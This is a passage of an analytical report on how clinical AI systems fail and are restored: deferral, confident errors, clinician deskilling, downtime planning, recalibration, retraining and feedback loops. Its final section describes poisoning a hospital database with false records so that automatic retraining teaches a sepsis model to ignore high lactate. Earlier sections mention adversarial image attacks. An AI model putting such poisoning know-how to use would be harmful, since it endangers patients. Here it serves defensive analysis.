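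Deferral also takes up radiologists' time when nothing is wrong. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal uncertainty, as Moskalenko and Kharchenko suggest, a hospital with 2,000 images a day refers 5% of them, or 100, on an ordinary day. At three minutes per image, a radiologist needs five hours to read them. Moving the threshold to the 99th percentile would cut the number to 20, but radiologists would catch fewer of the system's errors. If a new scanner then made 30% of images look uncertain, the radiologists would have 600 to read each day.

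### Confidently wrong

Deferral protects patients only if the model is uncertain when it is wrong. The brain-tumour study didn't test its rule on atypical or degraded scans, but Sadib and colleagues tested theirs on unfamiliar images. They chose their thresholds using a collection of 5,000 thyroid images, then applied the policy unchanged to 614 images from another collection.

| | Original collection | New collection |
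|---|---|---|
| Images referred to a radiologist | 31.1% | 63.0% |
| Coverage | 68.9% | 37.0% |
| Error rate on the cases kept | 4.7% | 36.6% |
| Biopsy recommendations that were correct | 95.1% | 62.4% |
| Harmless nodules recommended for biopsy | 10.4% | 22.0% |

The rule did respond to the unfamiliar images, since referrals doubled, but the error rate on the remaining cases rose almost eightfold. Part of the fall in correct biopsy recommendations came from the change in the mix of cases. Cancers made up 71.5% of the original collection and only 38.4% of the new one, which alone would have lowered the share of correct recommendations to about 83%. The rest of the fall, to 62%, came from the model performing worse.

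Most of these mistakes would lead to an unnecessary biopsy rather than a missed cancer. In the new collection, the system advised against a biopsy for only six images, none of which showed cancer. Under a stricter policy, the system referred 83.7% of the new images, and nearly a quarter of its biopsy recommendations were still wrong.

A separate detector for unfamiliar images might help. However, *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) warns that such detectors can mistake difficult but familiar cases for unfamiliar ones, and that too much deferral makes a system unusable in a clinic. Research cited in *OmniMed-Jev* also found that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when a model's confidence looks accurate overall.

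Deferral also misses many errors when the fault is in the model itself. Moskalenko and Kharchenko flipped random bits in 10% of the weights of a model that classifies small images of skin conditions. They had trained one version to withstand and recover from such faults and had corrected its uncertainty estimates. It answered about 91% of the images and got 19% of those wrong. A conventional version answered 96% and got 32% of those wrong.

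### Language models rarely abstain

Language models seldom decline to answer medical questions, even when they have good reason to. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed key facts from exam questions and added an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was right for 78% of a sample of the altered questions. The model abstained on only 13% of the questions where they judged it should.

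When the model abstained, it was right to do so 71% of the time, compared with 78% for a model abstaining at random. Machcha and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. The percentages would fit a sample of just 49 questions with 7 abstentions, so they are very uncertain. Across the wider experiment, larger models and prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning brought little improvement. Giving the models a way to abstain affected their uncertainty more than removing the facts did.

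More recent tests had similar results. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, replaced the correct answer in exam questions with "I abstain". Leading models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question. Exams may exaggerate the problem, because models that have seen many of them may have learned that one option is always correct.

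Setting a threshold on a language model's stated confidence may not help much either. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested five models and found that they often stayed highly confident when essential clinical information was missing. Proprietary models abstained more than open-weight ones but still made frequent confident errors, and prompts that stressed uncertainty made no meaningful difference. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) cites an audit of models that interpret brain MRI scans, in which the models' average stated confidence on wrong answers ranged from 82% to 97%. A hospital that deferred only answers with stated confidence below 80% would probably let most of those errors through.

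### How deferral affects doctors

The calculation for the 2,000 images assumes that the radiologist judges a referred case as well as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, for heart failure and for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

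All participants began with three cases without AI. In six more cases, one group saw all of the AI's predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions and a few correct ones. The results below cover only decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld, and compare them with the same kind of decisions made without AI.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
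|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed 11 more of every 100 needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the message as a hint that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. The increase was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may therefore help, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance.

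This was an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, which could have influenced the results. The difference in correct decisions (62% versus 55%) could also be due to chance. But the experiment favoured deferral in one respect, because about 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong, compared with 36% of the referred images in the brain-tumour example. For the sepsis alert, paging a nurse to examine the patient would probably be safer than showing a message that the model has deferred.

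### Who should switch the system off?

An automatic switch is faster than a human decision. System A in the earlier example ran for 15 days before anyone noticed the fault, but software that checked the unit of each lactate result could have switched to the simple score within minutes. It also wouldn't have needed a manager who fought to buy the product to be willing to turn it off. Moskalenko and colleagues list two relevant design principles. A system hit by an unknown disturbance should enter a "neutral" state until someone has diagnosed the problem, and people should serve as a backup only where they have enough time to step in. Both principles are engineering rules of thumb rather than findings from hospitals.

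However, people can take into account what the software doesn't measure. A drop in alerts may only mean that fewer patients are sick, which a doctor can check by asking the wards. The University of Michigan's hospital paused its sepsis alerts in 2020 partly because of nurses' complaints. An automatic rule also gives attackers a new target, since a few absurd lactate values might be enough to disable the alert.

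The strongest reason for caution is that a false alarm removes a useful alert. The harm depends on the alert's replacement. With four sepsis cases a day, the working alert catches 3.2 on average and the impaired one catches 2.

| Replacement | Effect if the alert is impaired | Effect if it was a false alarm | When switching pays off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score (70%) | 0.8 more patients caught a day | 0.4 fewer | More than 1 in 3 alarms are genuine |
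| Paper checklist (60%) | 0.4 more | 0.8 fewer | More than 2 in 3 alarms are genuine |
| Nothing | 2 fewer | 3.2 fewer | Never |

This calculation counts only missed patients. If an alert goes off so often that nurses can't do their other work, silencing it may still be right.

The imaginary hospital should therefore let software switch to the simple score when lactate fails a unit check, because that alarm is nearly always genuine. An unusual number of alerts should instead prompt a call to the engineer, and only a doctor should be able to turn the alert off completely. If the engineer doesn't respond within an hour, the software could switch to the simple score anyway, since a needless switch would lead to fewer than one extra missed patient every two days, on average.

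## Can clinicians take over when the AI fails?

Most fallback plans end with a person taking over from the AI. The imaginary hospital's last fallback mode, for example, is a nurse with a paper checklist. These plans work only if clinicians notice when the AI fails, can still do the work without it, and have time to do it. The evidence is limited, but it gives some reason to doubt all three conditions.

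### Noticing wrong advice

Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians follow some of an AI system's wrong advice. Even long experience does not fully protect them. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* reanalyses five public studies with 1,074 participants in total. One study tested 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, who each judged 24 cases before and after seeing the AI's advice. In the five cases where the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9% after they saw it.

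A final accuracy of 44% sounds as if the AI had ruined the participants' judgement, but they were right only half the time before they saw its advice. The framework therefore looks only at cases where the AI is wrong and calculates

change = accuracy after the advice − accuracy before the advice

Suppose two doctors each get two of the five cases right after seeing the AI's advice. The first had also got two right before seeing it, so he was already weak on these cases. The second had got all five right, then abandoned three correct answers because the AI was unreliable. A score based only on final answers would not distinguish between them, even though he needs more training in dermatology and she needs to learn when to distrust the AI.

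In another of the five studies, which used a trip-planning task, wrong advice lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, from 47.3% to 45.7%. Accuracy after the wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task and seemed to depend on the task's complexity, but it had varied in much the same way before the advice.

Resisting wrong advice is less useful if people resist good advice too. When the AI was wrong, the dermatology participants kept about 85% of their correct first answers. But when the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, they corrected it only about 10% of the time. They were fairly safe from the AI's errors largely because they seldom took its advice, so it also helped them little when it was working normally. In a similar study about art, participants who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right.

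People can adapt to an AI system that gets worse, but slowly. In a chess study, the share of good advice fell from 80% to 20% after the 20th of 30 problems. Participants had been choosing good moves about 70% of the time, but did so only 21% of the time over the next five problems and 33% over the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the advice did not become noticeably worse. Of the 48 participants whose earlier results were good enough for a comparison, only four recovered to at least 90% of their previous level.

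Training may not solve the problem. In a study of logical reasoning, a tutorial helped people judge their own performance more accurately but did not help them do better when the AI was wrong.

Conditions on a ward are probably harder. The dermatology participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's advice, whereas a nurse may see a reassuring score before she looks at the patient. She also learns the diagnosis days later, if at all. When the sepsis alert misses a patient, staff receive no advice to question.

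### Do clinicians lose their skills?

The best-known evidence that clinicians lose skills through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

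The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI tool was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. If the two groups of patients were comparable, the doctors missed adenomas in 60 more patients per thousand, with a statistical uncertainty range of 16 to 105.

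The study did not randomly assign patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may not have been comparable. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382. Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, who suggests tiredness or a tighter schedule could explain the lower detection rate. He also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience would lose a skill within three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

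Budzyń and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to Poland's suspension of its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, rather than to the AI. The suspension freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Adjusting for patients' age and sex did not weaken the result. But the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have helped show whether they were rushing.

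With the AI on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they found before they had the tool. The reason is unclear. Perhaps they had become less attentive even with AI, but a busier clinic or a different mix of patients would also lower detection rates, with or without the AI.

If the doctors did become less attentive, they may have lost a skill or only changed a habit. The difference matters little to a patient, but it affects the remedy, since a habit may be quicker to change back. Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest a change of habit. In one, doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI helped them. In the other, readers of mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

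A later trial found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. (Yuichi Mori co-wrote both this study and the Polish one.) The researchers measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, because this figure is available without waiting for laboratory results.

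| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the increase among less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. The trial does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are statistically compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also suggest that the experienced doctors may have been reluctant to use the tool effectively. If so, removing it would probably have little effect on them.

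The two studies can both be right. Pedersen and colleagues propose that any loss had time to fade among the Norwegian doctors, who worked without AI after it had gone for good, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They also describe a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline over three years, though doctors may improve over that long anyway.

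Other research does not settle whether doctors lose skill after using AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, which combines results from randomised trials, reports that none of the trials later tested doctors without AI.

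The Polish study is the more relevant one for fallback planning, because an outage happens while doctors are still used to having AI. It also casts doubt on whether regular days without AI would keep skills fresh. The Polish doctors already performed nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, and detection fell in those colonoscopies.

### How many people would it take?

Even if clinicians notice the failure and have kept their skills, there may be too few of them to take over. Suppose a group of hospitals takes 1,000 chest X-rays a day, and an AI system clears some of them as normal without a radiologist looking at them. A radiologist needs three minutes per X-ray and can read for six hours a day, so each can read 120 a day. The group employs only as many radiologists as it needs while the AI works. Now suppose the AI is unavailable for a day.

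| Share the AI clears | Radiologists on duty | Radiologists needed without AI | X-rays unread after one day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 9 | 400 |
| 70% | 3 | 9 | 640 |
| 90% | 1 | 9 | 880 |

If the AI clears a share s of the cases, losing it multiplies the radiologists' workload by 1/(1 − s). The workload doubles at 50% and grows tenfold at 90%. The group that saves the most on radiologists therefore has the fewest available to take over when the AI fails.

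With three radiologists on duty, the gap is 32 hours of reading. They could read all 1,000 X-rays by spending 65 seconds on each, but they would presumably miss more. It is safer to leave routine X-rays until the next day and read those from the emergency department the same day, so the radiologists need a way to sort the pile without the AI. Once the AI is working again, it can clear 70% of the 640 unread X-rays, which leaves 192. The three radiologists have time for about 60 extra X-rays a day, so they would catch up in a little over three days.

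Patients with sepsis can't wait for nurses to find time for the paper checklist. If it takes five minutes and nurses complete it three times a day for each of 100 patients, the imaginary hospital needs 25 extra hours of nursing a day, or about three eight-hour shifts. Without enough staff to fill it in, the checklist will find fewer than 60% of cases.

### Downtime procedures

Hospitals already plan for the loss of their computers, and plans for AI failure can build on that work. ONC, the US government's office for health IT, publishes the *SAFER Guides* (2025), eight sets of recommendations that hospitals can use to assess the safety of their electronic records. One of the guides, *Contingency Planning* (2025), covers times when staff can't use all or part of the record system.

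ONC recommends that every ward keep enough paper forms to care for its patients for at least eight hours, including forms for ordering tests and recording medicines. Staff should also have a backup copy of the records that they can read and print but not change, so that a nurse with the checklist could still look up yesterday's lactate. Ideally, the hospital updates this copy every hour and tests it every week.

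The plan must also give someone the authority to act. Jabin argues that when computers take over checks that clinicians used to make, clinicians can end up without the information or authority to correct an error. People who report incidents are often unsure whether the cause was their own action, the software or the data. ONC wants a written policy that states when to declare a downtime, who is in charge on the clinical and technical sides, and how everyone will hear about it. The hospital should keep paper copies on the wards and have a way to reach people that doesn't depend on the failed network, such as a chain of mobile phone calls.

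Many employees have never worked with paper records, so ONC recommends training and at least one unannounced drill a year. One drill a year is not much practice. If four teams of nurses take turns on a ward, each team takes part once every four years on average.

After the outage, staff have to bring the records up to date. ONC advises them to enter orders and similar information as coded data, and to scan any papers whose contents they don't enter. Patients who arrived during the outage have temporary numbers, which staff must match to the patients' permanent records. Engineers must also restart the connections between computer systems in the right order, because otherwise data in transit can disappear without warning.

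This work matters more when a hospital uses AI. If nurses only scan their notes, the sepsis alert may restart with several hours of vital signs missing and give sick patients low scores. The hospital should therefore keep using the checklist until the records are complete.

ONC treats an unacceptably slow record system as a kind of downtime, even though it is still running. Its downtime guide was not written for silent AI failures, and ONC's main addition on AI is in a separate guide on organisational responsibilities. But a hospital could also count an AI tool as down when it responds promptly but wrongly. Its policy would then need to specify who can declare the tool "down" while its scores are still on the screen.

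### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already scanning hospitals' internet services every few hours to detect cyberattacks. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025) reports that they found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the 1,098 services affected, they classed 239 as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing medical images and monitoring babies before birth.

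Among 52 healthcare organisations whose record connections failed, the median downtime was 5.1 hours. A quarter were down for more than about eight hours, which is how long ONC's minimum supply of paper forms would last. Dennis, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, cite a much longer average, more than 24 days, for hospitals that have to resort to downtime procedures after a cyberattack.

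Dennis and colleagues describe the response at their own organisation, ECU Health, which runs nine hospitals in North Carolina. About 60% of its 14,500 devices crashed. Most recovered after a restart, but technicians had to repair 729 by hand. Staff who knew both medicine and computing phoned every ward, then went there to help and put sticky notes on machines already reported. Nurses could keep giving medicines because many had recently received work phones, which still functioned.

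The record system stayed up, partly because the update happened to arrive just after midnight, when few people were working and many of the servers that deliver the records were idle. Dennis and colleagues report that care continued as usual and that most devices were working again within a day, though this is the organisation's own account.

The slowest part was reaching somebody with authority. The first reports of crashes came at 1:30 a.m., but the executive on call did not hear about the thousands of blue screens until 3:40, and the command centre opened at 5:30. A sepsis alert that had lost a third of its sensitivity would be much harder to report than a blue screen, because nurses would have no obvious fault to describe.

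The CrowdStrike evidence shows little about how well clinicians can take over from AI. Tully and colleagues measured whether services responded, not whether patients were harmed, and none of their examples of disrupted services is an AI tool. The University of Michigan's hospital worked without its sepsis alerts in 2020, but it chose to do so, and it lost little because the alerts had performed poorly.

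A hospital could learn more by running its own drill. For one day, it could hide the alert's scores from the nurses while a doctor watches the scores and steps in whenever the nurses miss a patient the alert has flagged. A single drill would show whether the nurses know where the checklist is and have time to use it, but with only four sepsis cases a day, it can't show whether the checklist finds 60% of them.

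## How is the required function restored?

While nurses or a simple score stand in for the AI system, engineers and doctors have to get it working again. They should contain the fault, diagnose it, choose the smallest repair that fixes the cause, test that repair, bring the system back in stages, and then review the patients the fault affected.

The imaginary hospital contains the fault by switching to the simple score, which doesn't use lactate. The engineers also stop automatic updates and save a copy of the data, scores and software, because a hasty repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

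A repair made without a diagnosis can hide the fault. After the unit change, the alert fires 12.5 times a day instead of 20. An engineer who knew only that could lower the threshold until it fired 20 times a day again, but the model would still misread lactate and page nurses about the wrong patients.

Once the engineers know that the unit has changed, they can repair the system with a single conversion. To test the repair, they can convert stored lactate results from before the change to the new unit and run them through the repaired system. Every patient should get the same score as the first time. This test can't show whether all five of the laboratory's machines now use the new unit, so the alert should first run for a few hours without paging anyone, then page staff on one ward, and then everywhere.

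The patients from the faulty period still need attention. If the fault lasted 15 days, rescoring them with the correct unit would reveal about 112 missed alerts, about 18 of them for patients with sepsis. Doctors will have found some of those 18 by other means, but somebody has to check. Errors from other systems can last longer. If a language model wrote 3,000 discharge summaries and left an allergy out of 2% of them, 60 patients will still have a dangerous document in their files long after the model is fixed.

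### Which repair for which fault?

The table gives rough times for the imaginary hospital.

| Cause | Repair | What it requires | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed or broken data feed | Correct the feed | Someone who knows the laboratory's data | Hours |
| Bad software update, damaged weights | Roll back to an earlier version | A complete working copy | Minutes to hours |
| Sepsis becomes more or less common | Recalibrate | Dozens of confirmed cases | Weeks |
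| The same measurements now mean a different risk | Retrain | Hundreds of confirmed cases or more | Months |
| Supplier withdraws the model, or it never suited the task | Replace | Another tested product | Months |

Rolling back means reinstalling an earlier version that worked. The saved copy has to include the model's weights, the alert threshold, the software libraries and the code that prepares the inputs. A rollback only undoes changes to the system, so it won't correct errors that arise because the patients have changed, for example after a new virus appears. With a hosted model, the hospital can roll back only if the supplier still offers the old version.

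The choice between recalibrating and retraining a model depends on how well it performs on new data. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, repeats an earlier rule that anyone updating a model on new data should first measure this performance. According to *Learning from drops*, a review of AI in cancer research, fairly conservative adjustments may be enough if the model still ranks patients well and only its predicted risk levels are inaccurate. If the meaning of the model's input measurements has changed, engineers may have to re-estimate some or all of their effects.

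### Recalibration

Recalibration adjusts a model's predicted risks to match observed rates without retraining the whole model. The simplest version works with log-odds. For a predicted risk p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The engineers add one constant to every patient's log-odds and convert the result back into a risk. They choose the constant so that the average predicted risk equals the rate they observe.

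Suppose the constant is 0.81. A patient with a predicted risk of 10% has log-odds of −2.20. Adding the constant gives −1.39, which is a risk of 20%. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, the log-odds rise from −0.85 to −0.04, which is a risk of 49%. In both cases the odds grow by a factor of 2.25.

Adding a constant never changes the order of patients, so the patient at 30% still ranks above the patient at 10%. The AUC depends only on that order, so it stays the same. If a model has lost discrimination, the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones, recalibration can't restore it and can make the loss harder to see. With an alert threshold of 30%, adding 0.81 has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 16%, which increases both sensitivity and the number of false alarms.

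A second version also multiplies the log-odds by a slope, which helps when predictions are too extreme. A slope of 0.5 turns 10% into 25% and 90% into 75%. The order of patients again stays the same if the slope is positive.

*External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* recalibrated a model that predicts heart and lung complications for Chinese patients having lung surgery. The researchers lowered the model's constant from −2.465 to −3.119, which turns a predicted risk of 20% into about 12%. The AUC was 0.694 before and 0.695 after. Re-estimating all the model's effects raised the AUC only to 0.703, and open-chest surgery then lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. That reversal could be due to chance, and such results make a complete refit riskier than changing only the constant.

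A model can still rank patients well after it has become unfit for its job. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients will need a bed. Without retraining, its AUC was 0.860 on the 2016 and 2017 data used to build it and averaged 0.875 over the next six years. But the average error in the predicted daily number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Some of that rise was inevitable because a model fits its training data better than new data. Bed managers would still want the totals corrected, and recalibration might have been enough.

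### Retraining

Retraining refits the model to newer data. Unlike recalibration, it can capture a change in what a fever predicts, but it needs more cases because it estimates many more parameters.

*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* (Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel, 2021) compares several ways of updating a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Schnellinger and colleagues replayed US records from 2010 to 2015 and updated the model every quarter. A quarter had about 456 patients, of whom 60 died. Recalibration estimated one number from these patients, and refitting estimated 15.

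| Quarterly update | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.603 | 0.118 |
| Recalibrate the constant | 0.605 | 0.113 |
| Refit on the latest quarter | 0.570 | 0.118 |
| Refit on the latest eight quarters | 0.602 | 0.113 |

A model refitted on one quarter of data ranked patients less accurately than the unchanged model. With two years of data, refitting did as well as recalibration but never better.

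The comparison probably favours recalibration. The share of patients who died had fallen from 17.8% to 13.2%, the kind of change that a constant can correct, and the model was weak to begin with. The updates also came sooner than any hospital could make them, because each one used the one-year survival of patients from the quarter that had just ended, which nobody would have known for another year.

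Updating a model when nothing has changed can do harm. When the event rate stayed constant in a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, updated models estimated risk less accurately than a model left alone. But retraining can help when there is plenty of data. In the study of emergency patients, retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. Retraining every three months did no better, with an average AUC of 0.892.

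### Forgetting and scarce labels

In continual learning, engineers keep training a model as new data arrive. Because the same weights serve old and new cases, this can overwrite what the model learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If the sepsis alert were updated using only data from patients in a viral winter, it might get worse at recognising bacterial sepsis, which will still occur in spring. Moskalenko and colleagues note that a large AI system can hardly adapt quickly and avoid forgetting at the same time.

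A recent study suggests that including old cases when retraining a model helps. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, used data from 496 young people with type 1 diabetes to predict weeks with repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They retrained a model on all past patients, on only the latest batch, or on a random sample from all periods that was about the size of one batch. The random sample did about as well as the full data. The latest batch gave less stable results and widened the gaps between groups of patients, for example between the sexes. Since the two small training sets were about the same size, the problem with the latest batch seems to be its narrowness rather than its size. But a batch held only around 20 patients, and the difference might be smaller at a hospital with thousands.

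New cases are useful for training only once their outcomes are known. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, a study of COVID-19 patients, explains that a short window of recent patients follows changes quickly but may hold too few cases, while a long window lags behind. The researchers chose the latest 2,000 patients. At 20 admissions a day, the imaginary hospital would need 100 days to fill that window, and the wave might have passed by then.

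Doctors can shorten the wait by labelling the most useful cases first. Moskalenko and Kharchenko recommend starting with the cases for which the model's predictions are least certain. This saves expert time, but it skips the cases that matter after the unit change, which are those the model gets wrong with high confidence.

### Learning from patients the model has influenced

When a sepsis alert helps prevent cases, it biases the data later used to retrain it. Suppose 100 patients have similar measurements and 40 of them would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alert flags all 100, and prompt antibiotics prevent 30 of the 40 cases. The records now show 10 cases, so a model retrained on them estimates the risk for such patients at 10%. If the alert threshold is 20%, the model doesn't flag the next 100 such patients, nobody treats them early, and 40 develop sepsis. The following round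 of retraining would then raise the estimated risk again, and the hospital could alternate between flagging and missing these patients for years.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) calls such a model a victim of its own success and also describes the opposite case, the self-fulfilling prophecy. In the paper's invented example, a model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance. The patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do others like him. After being retrained on their records, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance, even if better ECMO machines could by then save some of them.

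Recalibration has the same problem because it also compares predictions with recorded outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues would prefer models that predict what will happen under a stated treatment. Such models need good records of who received which treatment. Unless the data come from a randomised trial, they also depend on the assumption that nothing unrecorded influenced both the treatment and the outcome. A hospital could instead randomly choose which wards use the alert and compare the results, but the model may be out of date by the time the trial ends. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes the problem as unsolved and warns that updates may remove useful signals from a model. Before retraining the sepsis alert, the imaginary hospital should at least check how many of the apparent false alarms were for patients who received antibiotics.

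### Seven hospitals in Toronto

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested detection and repair together, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used 91 inputs, mostly laboratory tests and other hospital records, to predict every 24 hours whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data from 2010 to 2018, then ran it day by day on data from March 2019 to August 2020, as if it were in use.

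One detector compared the model's outputs for recent and earlier patients, so it didn't have to wait for outcomes. It detected a shift when one hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer, but not when two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which doctors use to detect heart damage. When BNP testing changed, AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The detector did not flag the pandemic as a whole, but it flagged the first wave in April 2020 when run on 14 days of data at a time.

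Another repair addressed differences between hospitals. A model trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but one trained at community hospitals did not work at academic ones. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by 0.04 at both types. Training only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at those hospitals, by 0.05. When the researchers trained the model further on increasing amounts of data from community hospitals, it got steadily worse at the academic ones, which looks like forgetting.

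For changes over time, Subasri and colleagues found that updates triggered by the detector did better than updates on a fixed schedule. The best settings updated the model every 120 days, using data from the previous 60 days to allow for the delay in recording outcomes. Each check for a shift used 1,000 hospital stays, which would take the imaginary hospital 50 days to collect. Too much training at each update caused forgetting.

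According to the paper, updating the model raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving it unchanged. That figure can hardly be right and may be a misprint. An AUC can't exceed 1, so the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than guessing. The model's AUC was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the diagnostic groups for which the paper gives results. Updating probably helped, but the paper is poor evidence of how much.

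The researchers also seem to have chosen their settings using the same months of data on which they measured the benefit, which makes the result look better than a new hospital should expect. Because they replayed old records, no doctor acted on the model's predictions, so those predictions could not distort its data as they might on a real ward.

### Adapters for image classifiers

Moskalenko and Kharchenko propose freezing the original model's weights and training adapters, which are small networks that engineers attach alongside blocks of the model. Engineers can easily undo this kind of update by removing the adapters, which restores the original model.

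Moskalenko and Kharchenko trained the adapters in advance on deliberate disturbances. They disturbed the model, let it adapt in 20 small steps, and calculated its integral resilience score (average performance over the recovery, relative to normal). They then adjusted some of the adapters to raise that score, and repeated the process up to 300 times with different faults, attacks and tasks.

As in the researchers' deferral results, the main task was sorting skin images, which came from one of the public MedMNIST datasets. The researchers flipped bits in the model's weights in one experiment and altered the images to mislead the model in another. Before each disturbed test, they trained the model on correct labels for the 10% of earlier images for which its predictions had been least certain. The table shows average accuracy over 100 runs, where images the model left unclassified count as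 errors.

| | Faults, conventional model | Faults, with adapters | Attack, conventional model | Attack, with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disturbance | 75.1% | 75.0% | 75.1% | 75.0% |
| First disturbed test | 65.2% | 72.2% | 68.3% | 73.5% |
| Second disturbed test | 65.9% | 73.7% | 70.8% | 74.9% |
| Stronger disturbance | 62.3% | 73.9% | 66.3% | 74.2% |

With adapters, the model lost about 3 points of accuracy to the first faults instead of 10, and it had almost recovered from the first attack by the second test. A vision transformer showed a similar advantage in the first disturbed tests, though it recovered more slowly.

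To measure the speed of adaptation, the researchers gave the skin model a new task and only 80 labelled images to learn it from. With adapters, its integral score rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for blood cells and from 0.74 to 0.82 for tissue samples. The vision transformer's score rose less, from 0.66 to 0.71 for blood cells and from 0.71 to 0.74 for tissue samples.

These are good results for a benchmark, but MedMNIST images are small and neatly labelled, while a hospital's scans are large, come from different machines and sometimes have disputed diagnoses. The disturbances were also artificial. A real memory fault would rarely damage a tenth of all weights, and if it did, the hospital could reload a clean copy, as the paper mentions, and lose no accuracy. The new jobs were partly familiar, because the adapters had practised during the rehearsal on random selections of classes from the same blood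 and tissue datasets. As in most such tests, the score does not count the time spent waiting for labels. The experiment tested adapters least on changes in patients or diseases, where they look most promising because no earlier copy of the model is right.

### Recovery after an attack

There is a good case for letting clinical AI update itself. Sáez, Ferri and García-Gómez (2024), in *Resilient Artificial Intelligence in Health*, describe an emergency call about a student struggling to breathe. The dispatch centre's AI system rates the case as not life-threatening, so the centre sends only a basic ambulance. In March 2020, the cause might have been COVID-19, which a system trained on earlier patients could not have taken into account. A system that adapted to the latest cases might have detected the danger before any engineer looked at the problem.

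But an attacker can imitate a new disease. Suppose an intruder adds false records to the imaginary hospital's database, showing patients with high lactate and no sepsis. A shift detector correctly detects that the data have changed. If this automatically triggers an update, the hospital's own repair process teaches the model that high lactate is harmless. It wouldn't take many records to do damage. The hospital sees 240 true sepsis cases in 60 days. Even if all of them had high lactate, adding 240 false records would mean that at most half of the patients with high lactate appeared to have sepsis.
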